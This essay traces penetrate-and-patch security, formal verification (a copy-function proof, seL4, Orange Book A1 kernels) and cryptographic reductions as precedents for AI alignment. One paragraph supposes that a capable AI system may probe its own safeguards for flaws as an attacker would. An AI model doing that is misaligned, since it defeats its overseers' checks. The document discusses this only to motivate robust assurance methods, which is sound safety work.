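# Formally verified software and provable security as precedents for AI alignment: when robust methods become practical

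## Two ways to secure a computer system: proof and repair

Computer security is the practice of keeping computer systems behaving as intended while someone tries to make them misbehave. Engineers have two broad ways to do this. They can release a system and repair flaws as people find them, which security researchers call penetrate-and-patch. Or they can write down in advance what the system must and must not do, and prove mathematically that it complies. When a computer checks the proof, this is called formal verification. Cryptographers use a related method called provable security. They prove that anyone who could break a given encryption scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The core of such a proof is a reduction, a procedure that uses any successful attack to solve the hard problem.

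Most of the difference between proof and repair shows up in a function of a few lines.

### A message and a buffer

Suppose a program receives messages over a network and must store each one before acting on it. The program sets aside a buffer, a 512-byte stretch of memory, and calls a small function to copy the message in. In C, a text ends with a zero byte, so the simplest such function copies characters one at a time until it has copied the zero. *Verif_strlib*, a chapter of the online verification textbook *Software Foundations*, prints this version under its standard name, strcpy. The code does not limit how much it copies. Given a message of 600 characters, the function fills the buffer and then writes the remaining 89 bytes, including the final zero, over whatever lies next to it in memory.

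On 2 November 1988, a flaw of this kind helped disrupt thousands of machines on the Internet. The finger daemon, a service that answered requests for information about a computer's users, read each request into a buffer that was also 512 bytes long, using a C routine with no length check, according to UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description*. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) described how a worm, a self-copying program, exploited this by sending the daemon 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends, and pointed it at instructions inside the message. Those instructions opened a command line for the worm on VAX computers, but the same bytes only crashed the daemon on Sun machines because the worm carried no Sun version of the attack.

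Programmers at Berkeley posted patches for the flaws the next evening, which is close to the best that repair can do. But Spafford observed that several other routines in the standard C library had the same defect, and that experienced programmers knew this and kept using them.

Programmers have replaced the copying function, strcpy, more than once. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions* lists its successors and their faults. One replacement, strncpy, limits how much it copies, but it may leave out the final zero, and a later function that looks for the zero then reads past the end of the buffer. Another, strlcpy, first reads the entire message to report its length, so it can run past the end of a message that lacks a zero. The kernel's developers now recommend strscpy, but the kernel is too large for them to replace every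 old call at once, and new uses of the old functions can appear while they remove the existing ones.

### What a thousand tests establish

Suppose a programmer tries to prevent this by making the function refuse any message longer than 512 characters. The programmer then tests it with a thousand messages of random length, between 1 and 10,000 characters, and sees no failure. The function is still wrong, because a message of exactly 512 characters passes the check and its final zero lands one byte past the end of the buffer. Each test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of using that length, so the thousand tests together had about a 9.5% chance of including it, and the programmer would also have had to notice a single stray byte.

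If p is the probability that the program fails on a message drawn in the same way as the test messages, the probability of passing all thousand tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The programmer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three such messages in a thousand will make the program fail. This is average-case assurance, a bound on how often a system fails when its inputs come from a particular source. The tests no longer support that bound if the source changes.

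But an attacker who reads the code will notice the comparison with 512, send 512 characters and succeed at the first attempt. To defend against the attacker, the programmer needs worst-case assurance, a claim about every input the attacker can send. In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier drew the same line between software that has to withstand random errors and software that has to withstand an intelligent opponent who wants it to fail at the worst possible moment. Keeping the software small does not remove the problem. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) examined protocols that computers use to identify one another, many of them only two to five messages long. Nobody noticed until 1994 that one protocol from 1982 let the recipient of a message use it to impersonate the sender.

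The attacker's advantage grows in large systems. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined an operating system with 1,000,000 bugs, each appearing on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours should expect to find one bug. The defender, with 10,000,000 hours of testing a year, finds far more bugs but is unlikely to have found that one. Anderson put the defender's yearly total at 100,000 bugs and the chance of a match at 10%, but the rates in his example give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which is worse for the defender. He saw a few ways out, among them a single change that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a compiler that prevents overflows, and a security-critical part small enough for the defender to find every bug in it.

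In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders have to be perfect. Gaynor argues that it makes anything short of perfection sound worthless, and that security teams have more to do than find, fix and prevent bugs. That seems right as advice to a security team. Patching usually makes a system harder to break into, which is enough for many owners, but it does not guarantee how the system will behave on every input.

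Testing can prove a program correct only if it covers every input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a complete set of tests is a proof, and this works when there are few inputs. But the number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to test. For messages of up to 600 characters, it has more than 1,400 digits. In *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a machine that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but never show their absence, as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. The remedy was to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure.

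### A proof over all inputs

Such reasoning starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the function must and must not do. The code that is supposed to meet it is the implementation. For the copying function a reasonable specification would be:

1. The function writes only to the 512 bytes of the buffer.
2. If the message has at most 511 characters, the buffer ends up holding all of it and a final zero, and the function returns 0.
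3. If the message is longer, the buffer ends up holding its first 511 characters and a final zero, and the function returns −1.

And here is an implementation:

```c
int copy(char *buffer, const char *message) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 512; i++) {
        buffer[i] = message[i];
        if (message[i] == 0) return 0;
    }
    buffer[511] = 0;
    return -1;
}
```

The proof rests on an invariant, a property that holds every time the program reaches a certain point. At the start of each pass through the loop, i is between 0 and 511, and the first i bytes of the buffer match the first i characters of the message, none of them zero. This is true on the first pass, when i is 0 and there is nothing to match. Suppose it is true at the start of some pass. The function writes to position i, which is inside the buffer. If the character there is the final zero, the function stops with the whole message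 in place, as clause 2 requires. Otherwise, one more character matches, i goes up by one, and the loop begins another pass only if i is still below 512. So the invariant holds on every pass. If the loop ends without reaching the final zero, the message has at least 512 characters, and the last two lines satisfy clause 3. Every write is inside the buffer, as clause 1 requires.

The argument did not depend on the contents of the message, so it covers every case, including the 512-character one that a thousand tests missed and those that no attacker has yet tried.

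People make mistakes in arguments like this, especially when the program runs to thousands of lines. Formal verification uses a computer to check them. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, the user writes the proof in a formal language and the software checks each step against the rules of logic. Software Foundations uses C's string functions as practice material for such proofs.

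A claim about every attack also needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's powers and their limits. Here the attacker can send any characters in any quantity, but cannot change the computer's memory in any other way or measure how long the function takes. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish three meanings of "secure": a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks open to somebody with specified powers. Proofs establish the third, but Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean the second.

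### What the proof leaves open

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the copying function, this includes the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker. It also includes the rest of the program, unless somebody has verified that too, because the proof holds only if the caller supplies a full 512 bytes of buffer and the message does not overlap it. seL4 is the operating-system kernel with the best-known proof of this kind, and its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof relies on. The list includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware.

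The specification needs the most scrutiny, because no proof can check it against what people wanted. The difference between what it says and what they wanted is called the specification gap. Clause 3 above allows the function to cut a long message short. If the message is a payment instruction whose last line cancels the first, the function can meet its specification and the bank will still send the money. No clause covers the unused part of the buffer either. After a short message, that part may still hold the tail of the previous user's message, and a later function that sends out all 512 bytes will leak it. Anderson and Needham describe a similar failure at a real bank, which stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the cash card but didn't tie the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card and withdrew other people's money with his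 own PIN, without having to break the encryption.

Tests are therefore still useful after the proof is complete. The seL4 developers still run them on verified code, partly to check whether the kernel's interface behaves as they intended when they wrote the specification.

Hardware can behave in ways that the proof's model rules out. The proof assumes that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. In a rowhammer attack, the attacker accesses some cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change too. Murray and van Oorschot point out that this does not refute the proof, which is about the model, though it matters a good deal to the machine's owner.

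The copying function also takes longer over longer messages, so an observer with a good clock can estimate a message's length without reading it. The proof still holds, because the specification contains nothing about duration. Spectre, a subtler attack that became public in January 2018, exploits the way modern processors guess ahead. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a length check much like the one in the loop above. While the processor is still evaluating the check, it may provisionally carry out the forbidden access. It discards the result, but the access leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can detect them by timing. In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reported that work to cover such channels in a proof for seL4 was still under way.

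Proof still gives better grounds for confidence than testing. Murray and van Oorschot compare it with fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software and watches for memory errors. Fuzzing also provides a guarantee, but it assumes that the software in use will only enter states it entered during fuzzing. For any sizeable program, that assumption is almost certainly false. The assumptions behind a proof may well be true, and engineers can examine them one at a time.

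### Robust and practical

A method is robust if its guarantee covers every attack within a stated model, including attacks nobody has thought of. It is practical if ordinary developers can apply it to systems in real use with effort and expense they will accept. We can infer little about how practical a method is from how robust it is, or vice versa.

Random testing takes little effort and anyone can do it, but it guarantees little beyond the inputs tried. Patching is more practical still, because developers can spread the work over time and do most of it after the product has sold. However, a patch protects only against the flaw it fixes. The new finger daemon stopped the 1988 attack on that service but left unchecked buffers in other programs. Proof is highly robust, but its practicality depends heavily on the size of the thing to be proved. Proving a copying function correct is a student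 exercise, while developers measure the effort for an operating-system kernel in person-years, each equal to a year's work by one person. Murray and van Oorschot note that proofs are also brittle, since changing one line of code can invalidate large amounts of finished reasoning, and that developers have few reliable ways to predict the effort before they begin.

A method can become more practical while its guarantee stays the same. Dijkstra's exhaustive test of the multiplier would have taken 30,000 years. A computer that performs ten billion multiplications a second, which is not unusual now, would finish the same test in three weeks.

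Proofs about programs have also come into wider use, for reasons that are harder to pin down. According to Murray and van Oorschot, people had used them to build secure systems for at least five decades by 2018, but for most of that time few developers outside research and government projects adopted them. The number of verified systems then rose steeply and came to include software for encrypted web connections, messaging and distributed computing. Possible reasons include cheaper computation, better tools, smaller targets to verify, and buyers who had lost enough to pay for prevention.

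AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are capable and unobserved. Researchers in this field have a particular reason to ask when robust methods become practical, because a capable AI system may search for flaws in its own safeguards as an attacker does. Assurance that the safeguards work in the average case is weak protection against such a search. If robust methods for AI are impractical today, it matters whether the obstacles are temporary, as they were for verified software in 1975, or more lasting.

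## Military attempts to replace patching with verified systems, 1967 to 2010

The US armed forces made the first large attempt to replace patching with proofs that systems were secure. They were responding to time-sharing, which arrived in the 1960s and let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Earlier machines ran one person's job at a time, and the military could protect secret data by locking the room. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users at once. Their programs and data sat in the same memory, and only the operating system kept them apart. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the military's concern with computer security to this change.

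Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US communications and intercepts foreign ones, told a 1967 conference to treat every user's program as hostile. Some commercial systems stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but still let it read that memory, so they could not protect secrets. Peters wanted the most sensitive code to be small and certified free of errors for all possible inputs and timings. He expected a properly designed system to cost perhaps 10% more than a barely acceptable one.

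A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation took up the question that October and delivered a classified report in February 1970. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* stresses its finding that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a machine open to people without clearance. This was a problem for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which wanted to plan all its cargo and passenger flights on the same computers. Most of the flights were unclassified, but a few were secret.

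Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, thought Ware's group had listed problems and offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study, led by the consultant James P. Anderson (not the Anderson of *Programming Satan's Computer*). This panel estimated that the Air Force was wasting $100 million a year because it could not safely mix levels of secrecy on one machine. It judged that patching the existing systems would be difficult, expensive and probably futile, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

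### Why penetrate-and-patch does not end

The evidence for that judgement came from tiger teams, groups of specialists who tried to break into military systems with official permission. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the cases he had worked on. On an IBM machine that held sensitive Air Force procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. At the Pentagon, the GCOS operating system copied part of its password list into memory to check each login and left the copy where a user could print it. Another government organisation worked hard to fix basically the same system, and the team got round the fixes. In every case the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

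The hardest target was Multics, an operating system designed from the start for security. Karger and Schell report in *Thirty Years Later* that its manufacturer, Honeywell, at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve it because the company considered Multics secure enough already. Their 1974 evaluation provided evidence that it was not. One flaw let a user change a request after Multics had checked that the user was entitled to it but before Multics carried it out. The team also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks for anyone with the right password, in Honeywell's master copy. The trap door took fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon.

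Schell wrote that the manufacturer could not find the trap door even when told how it worked. It was found about a year after the report, during a security audit at General Motors, because it happened to return an odd error. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trap door. If it opens with a password of ten lower-case letters, a million random guesses have less than one chance in 100 million of opening it.

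Honeywell then corrected every flaw that the team had reported. The team broke in again, through a new flaw that the corrections had created.

Schell's case against penetrate-and-patch grew out of episodes like this. The flaws were mostly oversights by competent people working on a hard design problem, and whoever wrote the repairs faced the same problem and could make similar oversights. New testers also kept finding holes after earlier teams had found all they could, so a failed search did not prove that a system was secure. Schell compared trusting such a result to the Germans' trust in the Enigma cipher machine, which rested on the lack of any known break. He thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to penetrate, because the greater danger would come when a tiger team failed and somebody took the failure as proof of security.

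Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* reports the same experience from other teams. Repaired systems were easier to penetrate the next time, and testers learned to attack the patches first. But Schaefer also says that researchers used tiger teams to create demand for security research when money was short, so they were not neutral observers. The break-ins support the claim that no number of repairs can guarantee a system is secure, and the military needed that guarantee for uses such as missile targeting. A few years of break-ins in the 1970s don't show, however, that decades of patching leave a system no safer.

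### A small kernel and a mathematical model

Schell proposed instead to move every security decision into one small part of the system and prove that part correct. The Anderson panel called the idea a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely. The software that implements it is called the security kernel. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the operating system can contain any number of bugs, or even be written by an enemy, without exposing secrets. A demonstration kernel built by the MITRE Corporation, a government research contractor, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

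To prove a kernel secure, its designers first had to define "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE did so between 1972 and 1976. Give every file and every running program a level L, from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret. In simplified form, their model has two rules:

1. A program p may read a file f only if L(p) ≥ L(f).
2. A program that reads f may write to a file g only if L(g) ≥ L(f).

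The first rule is the ordinary one for paper documents. The second deals with Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly copying data. When a general runs such a program, it can read top-secret files, and without the second rule it could copy them into an unclassified one. Suppose that data passes through a chain of files f₀, f₁, …, fₙ. Each copy requires a program that reads one file and writes the next, so the second rule ensures that L(f₀) ≤ L(f₁) ≤ … ≤ L(fₙ). Top-secret data therefore never reaches an unclassified file by copying, however many programs handle it and whoever wrote them.

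Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation preserves the rules. The proof uses the same reasoning as the loop invariant for the copying function. An evaluator can therefore check the kernel's operations one by one instead of trying to imagine attacks. Schell concluded that such a design was penetration-proof, even against attacks that its designers had never considered.

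The model's specification had a gap, though. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest security level. Every state then obeys both rules, but everyone can read everything. The chain argument above fails here because it assumes that levels stay fixed. Specialists disputed whether System Z refuted the model, but it showed that a system could satisfy the theorem and still leak secrets.

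Real systems also needed some programs that could not follow the model's rules. A program that manages printing for all classification levels has to read top-secret files and also send unclassified ones to the printer, which breaks the second rule. Designers exempted such programs and then had to establish separately that each was trustworthy.

Programs could also leak information through covert channels, which pass information without writing to a file. Suppose the system blocks changes to a file while a program is reading it. A top-secret program can signal one bit by either opening an unclassified file or leaving it closed, and an unclassified program can read that bit by trying to write to the file. Designers could not remove all such channels without badly slowing the computer, so they settled for limiting how fast the channels could carry information.

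### What class A1 required

The Air Force stopped its programme in August 1976. According to Schell, the programme had completed $8 million of work and needed about $10 million more over four years to finish a full prototype. Other agencies carried on, and in the late 1970s Stephen Walker at the Pentagon changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them for free, and let buyers choose from a list. The DoD Computer Security Center published the criteria on 15 August 1983 as the *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The table lists the classes with the examples that, according to Schaefer, the drafters had in mind in 1982.

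| Class | Main requirement | Example from the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users identify themselves and control access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | As C1, with a record of what each user does | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
| B1 | Secrecy labels and compulsory rules for some users and files | GCOS with added security |
| B2 | Compulsory rules throughout, a security model, attention to covert channels | Multics |
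| B3 | A structure that meets the reference monitor's conditions | The planned kernel version of Multics |
| A1 | As B3, with a formally specified and verified design | SCOMP, a Honeywell communications processor |
| A2 (dropped before publication) | Proof that the code matches the specification | None |

An A1 proof covered a system's design. The developers wrote a formal specification of the kernel and used an approved software tool to prove that it obeyed the security model. They then had to argue, largely by inspection, that the code followed the specification. A1 did not require a proof of the code, the compiler or the hardware. For the copying function, the equivalent would be to prove that the three clauses of the specification are safe, then rely on a careful reader's judgment that the C code obeys them.

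The drafters left out code proofs because fewer than 200 specialists could produce them, and the work was slow. On one successful project, a communications program of just over 4,000 lines, a specialist verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take between 36 and 109 person-years. SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote a 400-page specification for its Provably Secure Operating System, but after seven years the team suggested that the P might stand for "potentially". A team at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35 to 40% of a kernel and never finished.

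Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the official arrangement a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could write a specification while another wrote code that didn't match it. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that code proofs are irrelevant if the design is wrong, and that a manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved a whole system. Both had a point. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the programmers finished before the specifiers, who then derived the specification from the code. This defeats the purpose, because the specification will include the code's mistakes.

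### The 1979 dispute over program proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a more general objection in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a written proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem, since many published proofs turn out to be wrong. Colleagues find errors as they read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Nobody would do this for the proof of a program, they said, because it is long, tedious and of interest to almost no one but the program's owner. They added that real programs change constantly and that their specifications can be as complicated as the programs themselves.

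Machine checking answers the first part of this objection, since a computer can check a long and tedious proof that no colleague would read. People then have to trust the checker, but it can be a fairly small program that gets tested on many different proofs. De Millo and his colleagues had already objected that a bare verdict of "verified" gives no understanding. Understanding matters to a mathematician, but much less to someone who wants to know whether a kernel leaks information.

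In 1979 machine checking was still mostly a hope. When Honeywell verified SCOMP for its A1 rating a few years later, the tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so people did many parts by hand. The objection about specifications has held up better. The specification for the kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built for its VAX computers would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and people would have had to judge all of them for themselves.

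### Products that few people bought

The Orange Book was designed for manufacturers to start at C2 and work their way up, and B1 was nicknamed "training wheels". But in Lipner's table of evaluations, of 76 completed between 1984 and 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four at A1.

Evaluation was slow. The evaluators had to apply the book's wording to products its authors had not foreseen, and when they asked them what a phrase meant, the authors often disagreed. Each question went through rounds of proposal and comment that could last from weeks to years. Schaefer, then the evaluation centre's chief scientist, recalls that the rulings always seemed to add requirements, and that some manufacturers gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. In 1984 the System Development Corporation began work on BLACKER, a set of devices to secure a military network. BLACKER received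 its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

DEC's VAX security kernel had most of these problems at once. DEC conceived it in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never completed its formal specification. But the computers it ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models. The team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting local computers, to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also built for time-sharing, while customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls threatened sales even to NATO allies. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the product in 1990 after concluding that it would lose money.

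Honeywell brought SCOMP to market as the first product with an A1 rating. It sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so Honeywell dropped the formal work.

The government itself was a reluctant customer. Its agencies would ask for strong security in tenders and then waive the requirement. In one case a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, on the grounds that this would be anticompetitive because only Multics had reached it. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's list. In 1987 the government settled for a policy that systems handling national security information should reach C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Buyers complied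 almost automatically, because most manufacturers were already having their standard products evaluated at C2.

The cost of the proofs does not seem to explain why these attempts failed. The best available figures come from LOCK, a secure operating system that the NSA's evaluation centre sponsored and that aimed for an A1 rating. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) puts the cost of its development from 1987 to 1992 at about $23 million, including 211,391 hours of software work. Formal specification and proof added 58% to the cost of the security-critical software, which was much more than the 10% Peters had expected but still affordable for a defence project. The work uncovered 68% of the flaws found in the critical security mechanisms.

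The proofs covered too little of the product. When the team turned LOCK into a mail guard, which passed e-mail between classified and less classified networks, only 14% of the flaws it found were of a kind that formal methods could detect, and a customer needed the rest fixed too.

### Competing explanations of the failure

Lipner's explanation is mainly economic. The government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products, and neither commercial nor government buyers valued the features that the Orange Book required. The compulsory secrecy rules were also hard to work with. In a Navy experiment, a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. Lipner adds that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others in the late 1990s, but very few of those products had come close to A1, so this is little evidence about whether proof improves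 security.

Schell has maintained that the method worked and that people abandoned it. In 2002, he and Karger pointed to the VAX kernel and to GEMSOS, a kernel that completed an A1 evaluation and later ran on the open Internet. They wrote that manufacturers claimed customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered it to them in a mainstream product. GEMSOS is good evidence that a small company could build such a kernel, but the VAX kernel is weaker evidence because nobody finished its specification or its evaluation.

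At a 2013 conference, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He gave BLACKER and Multics as examples, and NSA veterans in the audience recalled a Multics machine that the agency had run for some 20 years without patching (Smith, *TCSEC*, 2013). Smith replied in *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), an article on his website Cryptosmith, that "bug-free" meant "too hard to patch". Owners protect such a system from the outside with guards, restricted connections and special procedures, which Smith also counts as patches. Smith had also used a Multics machine that did receive updates. He had only second-hand evidence on BLACKER, from a colleague who told him that it had passed its A1 evaluation but was not considered safe to deploy.

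Smith seems to have the stronger argument. Twenty years without a patch does not show that the machine was secure, and Schell himself argued in 1979 that the absence of a known break-in does not demonstrate security. Schell also dismissed the LOCK figures because, he said, the project had not followed the A1 process correctly, but Smith says Schell had no documents to support this. Their dispute does not weaken the older claim that a kernel with a correct proof would withstand every attack within its model. No A1 product fully tested that claim, because A1 did not require proof of the code.

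### The end of separation-kernel certification

The Common Criteria, an international scheme that grades assurance from EAL1 to EAL7, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. According to Heiser (2019) in *Verification and seL4*, EAL6 requires a formal statement of the requirements, and EAL7 also requires a formal specification and design. Even EAL7 accepts an informal argument that the implementation is correct, so the gap that Boyer and Moore had complained about remained.

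The last serious American effort at these levels concerned separation kernels. A separation kernel divides one computer into compartments and controls what passes between them, but leaves other software to enforce the rules for secret and top secret data. That makes it smaller and more widely useful than the kernels of the 1980s. The US government published standard requirements for such kernels, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, aimed at EAL6 and EAL7. In 2008 a commercial kernel, Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, was certified at EAL6 with some additions.

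By developers' rule of thumb, EAL6 cost about $1,000 per line of code, or $10 million for a kernel of 10,000 lines. An evaluation at EAL4, the usual level for commercial products, cost between $150,000 and $350,000, according to 2006 government figures that Smith cites. In 2010 the NSA gave up certification under the profile, objecting that a conforming kernel did not, by itself, give enough confidence in the larger system. A year earlier, the developers of seL4 had completed a proof that extended to the kernel's code, which neither A1 nor EAL7 required.

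## Proofs of security in cryptography, 1982 to 2026

While the Orange Book's evaluators struggled with kernels, cryptographers made security proofs easy enough for everyday use. Encryption schemes are smaller than kernels, often fitting on one page with the proof on a few more, and cryptographers also settled for proving less than they wanted.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

Cryptography already had one perfect method, the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender combines each message bit with the matching key bit by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The result is the ciphertext, and the receiver XORs it with the same key to recover the message. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext 1011. The message was 0001 if the key was 1010, or 1110 if the key was 0101.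 Each of the sixteen possible messages corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext except the message's length.

Claude Shannon of Bell Labs named this property perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). It holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the paper, which Shannon first wrote as a classified report in 1945, also contained a proof that every unbreakable cipher must meet the same requirements as the pad. Under perfect secrecy, every message must remain possible after the attacker has seen the ciphertext, so each message needs a key that decrypts the ciphertext to it. One key cannot decrypt the same ciphertext to two different messages, so there must be at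 least as many keys as messages, and the key has to be as long as the message.

This makes the pad impractical for most purposes. To send a gigabyte, the two parties must first exchange a gigabyte of key by some other secure route, and they can never use it again. If they do, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. Soviet offices reused pads in the 1940s, so American codebreakers were able to read some of their cables.

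Perfect secrecy also has a specification gap. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change the amount without being able to read it.

### A guarantee against limited attackers

Public-key encryption removed the need to exchange a secret key in advance, but at first it had no satisfactory definition of security. In RSA, published in 1978, the public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a message m, treated as a number, by computing mᵉ mod N, the remainder when mᵉ is divided by N. As far as anyone knows, reversing this requires knowing the primes or doing an impractical amount of computation. However, the same message always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who suspects that a message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt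 both and compare the results with the ciphertext.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that ruled this out, and a scheme that provably met it. They replaced Shannon's unlimited attacker with one limited to a feasible amount of computation, and assumed that one particular mathematical problem was hard. The resulting security is a form of what Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls computational security, which measures a scheme by the effort needed to break it.

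Cryptographers now usually state the definition as a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, and tries to tell which it is. Guessing works half the time, and a scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better. The two messages can be as simple as "yes" and "no". Ordinary RSA fails this test because it involves no randomness. Any secure scheme must be randomized, so that encrypting the same message twice gives different results.

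Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder of some r² on division by N. A quick calculation identifies about half of all numbers as non-squares. Half of the rest are squares, and nobody knows a fast way to tell which without the prime factors of N. The public key is N together with a number y that passes the quick test but is not a square. The sender picks a random r and computes r² mod N to encrypt 0, or y·r² mod N, which is not a square, to encrypt 1. With the toy values N = 77, y = 6 and r = 10, the bit 0 becomes 23 and the bit 1 becomes 61. The receiver knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and checks the remainders on division by 7, which are 2 and 5. Modulo 7, 2 is a square and 5 is not, so 23 decrypts to 0 and 61 to 1.

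### A reduction step by step

Suppose a program wins the game against this scheme 60% of the time. A reduction turns that program into a method for recognising squares. The method takes N and a number x that passes the quick test, and must decide whether x is a square.

1. The solver gives the attacking program N and x as if they were a public key, with x in the place of y.
2. The solver tosses a coin to choose a bit, encrypts the bit under this key and gives the program the result.
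3. If the program guesses the bit, the solver answers "not a square". Otherwise the solver answers "square".

If x is not a square, the key is genuine and the program guesses correctly 60% of the time. If x is a square, then r² and x·r² are both random squares, so the ciphertext contains no information about the bit and the program guesses correctly only 50% of the time. The solver can repeat the experiment, multiplying x by a new random square each time, and count the correct guesses. Over a thousand runs, the expected count is 600 if x is not a square and 500 if it is. A solver who uses 550 as the threshold will be wrong about once in a thousand times.

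The argument doesn't depend on how the attacking program works, so it covers every feasible attack on the scheme within the rules of the game, including attacks nobody has invented, as long as recognising squares is hard. Nobody has proved that it is hard, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which remains a major open problem.

The scheme made messages too large to be practical. With an N of 1,024 bits, each bit of the message becomes a 1,024-bit number, so a kilobyte grows to about a megabyte. The security definition also left out chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which an attacker submits ciphertexts and learns something about how they decrypt. Many real systems allow this. An attacker could learn a bit encrypted with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme by multiplying its ciphertext by a random square, which gives a different ciphertext for the same bit, and asking for the new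 ciphertext's decryption. By the early 1990s theorists had schemes that withstood such attacks, but they were far too slow for ordinary products.

### Random oracles and concrete bounds

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out to close this gap between theory and products in *Random Oracles are Practical* (1993). They focused on hash functions, public procedures that turn data of any length into a short, random-looking string. Product designers already used hash functions widely, but researchers could prove little about them. Bellare and Rogaway proposed replacing the hash function, in the proof only, with a random oracle, an imaginary public box that gives a fresh random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated.

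In one signature scheme, the signer hashes the message to a number about as large as N and applies the private RSA operation, which finds the number whose e-th power gives that hash. Suppose a program can forge such signatures, and a solver wants the e-th root of some number z. The solver acts as the oracle and answers the program's hash queries. It answers most of them with sᵉ, choosing a random s each time. Because it knows that s is the root, it can sign those messages on request. It answers one query, chosen at random, with z. If the program forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the e-th root of z.

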